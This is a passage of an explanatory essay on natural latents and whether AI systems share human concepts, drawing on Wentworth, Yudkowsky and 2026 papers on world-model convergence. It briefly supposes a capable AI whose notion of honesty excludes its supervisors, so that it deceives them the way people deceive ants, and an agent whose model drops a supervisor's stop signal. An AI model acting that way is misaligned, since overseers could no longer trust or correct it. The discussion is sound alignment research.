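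This conclusion doesn't apply to the position-only planner because it doesn't meet the mediation condition. If the vase is intact half of the time, earlier and later images still share 1 bit of information about it once we know the robot's positions. The mediation error is then 1 bit, so the theorem allows 1 bit of uncertainty about the vase, which is the most there can be. The theorem covers agents that explain observations, while a value-preserving abstraction has to explain rewards, so the theorem is more relevant to world models trained on prediction than to those trained on reward.

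A small mediation error can also hide a rare harm. Learning whether an accident with a probability of 0.001 has happened provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average, so an agent could ignore the accident and have a mediation error no larger than that. The bound of 0.12 bits from the coin example would guarantee nothing about any yes-or-no fact that holds in less than about 1.6% of cases.

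The stop signal can fail the redundancy condition. If a supervisor turns it on for one step, and it affects neither the robot's movement nor anything else, only one image contains any trace of it. By the converse theorem, an agent can then explain every link between earlier and later images without representing the signal. The same holds for a near miss with a person who simply walks on.

In practice a stop signal usually has consequences, since a supervisor will shout or run to the robot if it keeps going. An agent that has to predict the supervisor's behavior would then benefit from tracking the signal. Designers could also add redundancy, for example by leaving the signal on, adding a sound and recording the signal in a log that the agent has to predict. This would make the signal harder to drop, but adding it directly to the agent's state is simpler and more reliable.

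Some values seem unable to meet the redundancy condition, even in principle. *The Pointers Problem* stresses that people care about differences that can't be seen from outside, such as whether a smile is genuine. If no observation settles that question, no observable part determines the answer, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Even where the result applies, it proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

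### Concepts that depend on who has them

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that agents are most likely to share the concepts that matter least for control. In a reply to Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he writes that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective, for example, because it depends on who is trying to understand. He considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, an agent's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

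This would affect many distinctions that matter for oversight, such as whether a supervisor would object to a plan or has really understood it. Unlike whether a lamp is on, these are not plain facts about the environment.

One commenter replies that predicting people also requires knowing what goes on inside them. A model that predicts human behavior efficiently would then probably represent human values fairly explicitly, much as knowing the correct answer helps in predicting students' mistakes. The commenter doesn't expect the AI to share those values, but thinks researchers might be able to find them in its model. Wentworth sees about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the concepts. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks nearly all technical approaches to alignment would fail, including instructing an AI in human terms.

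The theory has barely covered such cases so far. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a researcher studying natural latents, objects that the standard examples are gases, coins and dogs, and very rarely anything like friendship or loyalty. It proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. In the comments, one reader doubts that even "chair" is natural, since rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

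Another reader asks whether honesty would make sense to a superintelligent agent. People who set ant traps deceive the ants, but hardly anyone would call this dishonest, because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. A much more capable agent might regard people the same way, and would then have a concept of honesty that doesn't cover its dealings with its supervisors.

### Evidence from trained models

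The Platonic representation hypothesis is that different neural networks converge on a shared model of reality. Li, Ma and colleagues tested it on world models for five simulated tasks in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026). They combined the same kind of predictor with different image encoders, which they kept fixed during training. To compare two models, they checked whether situations close together in one model's internal states were also close together in the other's.

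Over ten rounds of training, predictors with two other transformer encoders, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to a reference model on most tasks. The researchers also joined layers from two different models with a small trained adapter, and several of these combinations still planned well. The predictor with a ResNet encoder, an older convolutional design, did not clearly converge toward the reference model.

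That predictor had a 26% success rate at pushing an object into place, compared with 90% for the reference model. But in a maze it succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more than three larger models from the reference model's family, which succeeded in 72–74%. So a model can plan about as well as others without sharing their internal structure.

The measured similarity may also overstate the convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses work by Gröger and colleagues, which suggests that some of the apparent agreement between networks comes from chance correlations. Even if models converge with each other, they may not converge with people. For example, planners that track only the robot's position would agree with each other perfectly, but none of them would represent the vase.

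Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy but assumes that both agents make identical predictions. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies transducers whose predictions differ slightly. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations with certain probabilities. For unrestricted transducers, similar predictions do not guarantee similar internal structures, because even some simple behaviors can be implemented with very different ones.

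The result is positive for minimal linear transducers, which represent states as vectors and use no more dimensions than they need. If a behavior requires only finitely many dimensions, all minimal linear models of sufficiently similar behaviors map approximately onto the same model, with an error proportional to the difference in behavior. Under further assumptions, a similar result holds for transducers whose next state follows from the current state, the action and the observation. Cifuentes notes that no experiment has yet found linear transducers inside neural networks.

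Minimality makes models comparable by removing everything that isn't needed to predict the observations, which can include things that matter for safety. For example, if the observations consist only of the robot's positions, the minimal model has no vase in it. Similarly, the theorem by Richens and colleagues guarantees a model only of what the agent's goals refer to.

### Having a concept and planning with it

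An agent that represents the vase, the stop signal and everything else people care about may still ignore them, as the grid robot does even without any abstraction. Yudkowsky suspects that most of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this problem. Even if there is a short translation from human concepts to the AI's concepts, he doubts that current training methods can reliably make an AI pursue what the translation identifies.

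Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect those methods to manage it either. His own plan, described in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, find a good target among them and redirect the AI's search toward it. Shared concepts would make this possible but wouldn't be enough on their own. One commenter objects that the target would have to cover how people's values change as they learn and reflect, and doubts that an AI would form such a concept unless someone taught it.

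Wentworth considers natural latents a first step and lists questions they leave open, including how a model should represent the information they identify and what laws relate high-level variables to each other. He also considers it wide open how trained networks store the structure of their environment. Until researchers can answer that question, they have no general way to check whether a network has kept the stop signal, other than testing for that signal specifically.
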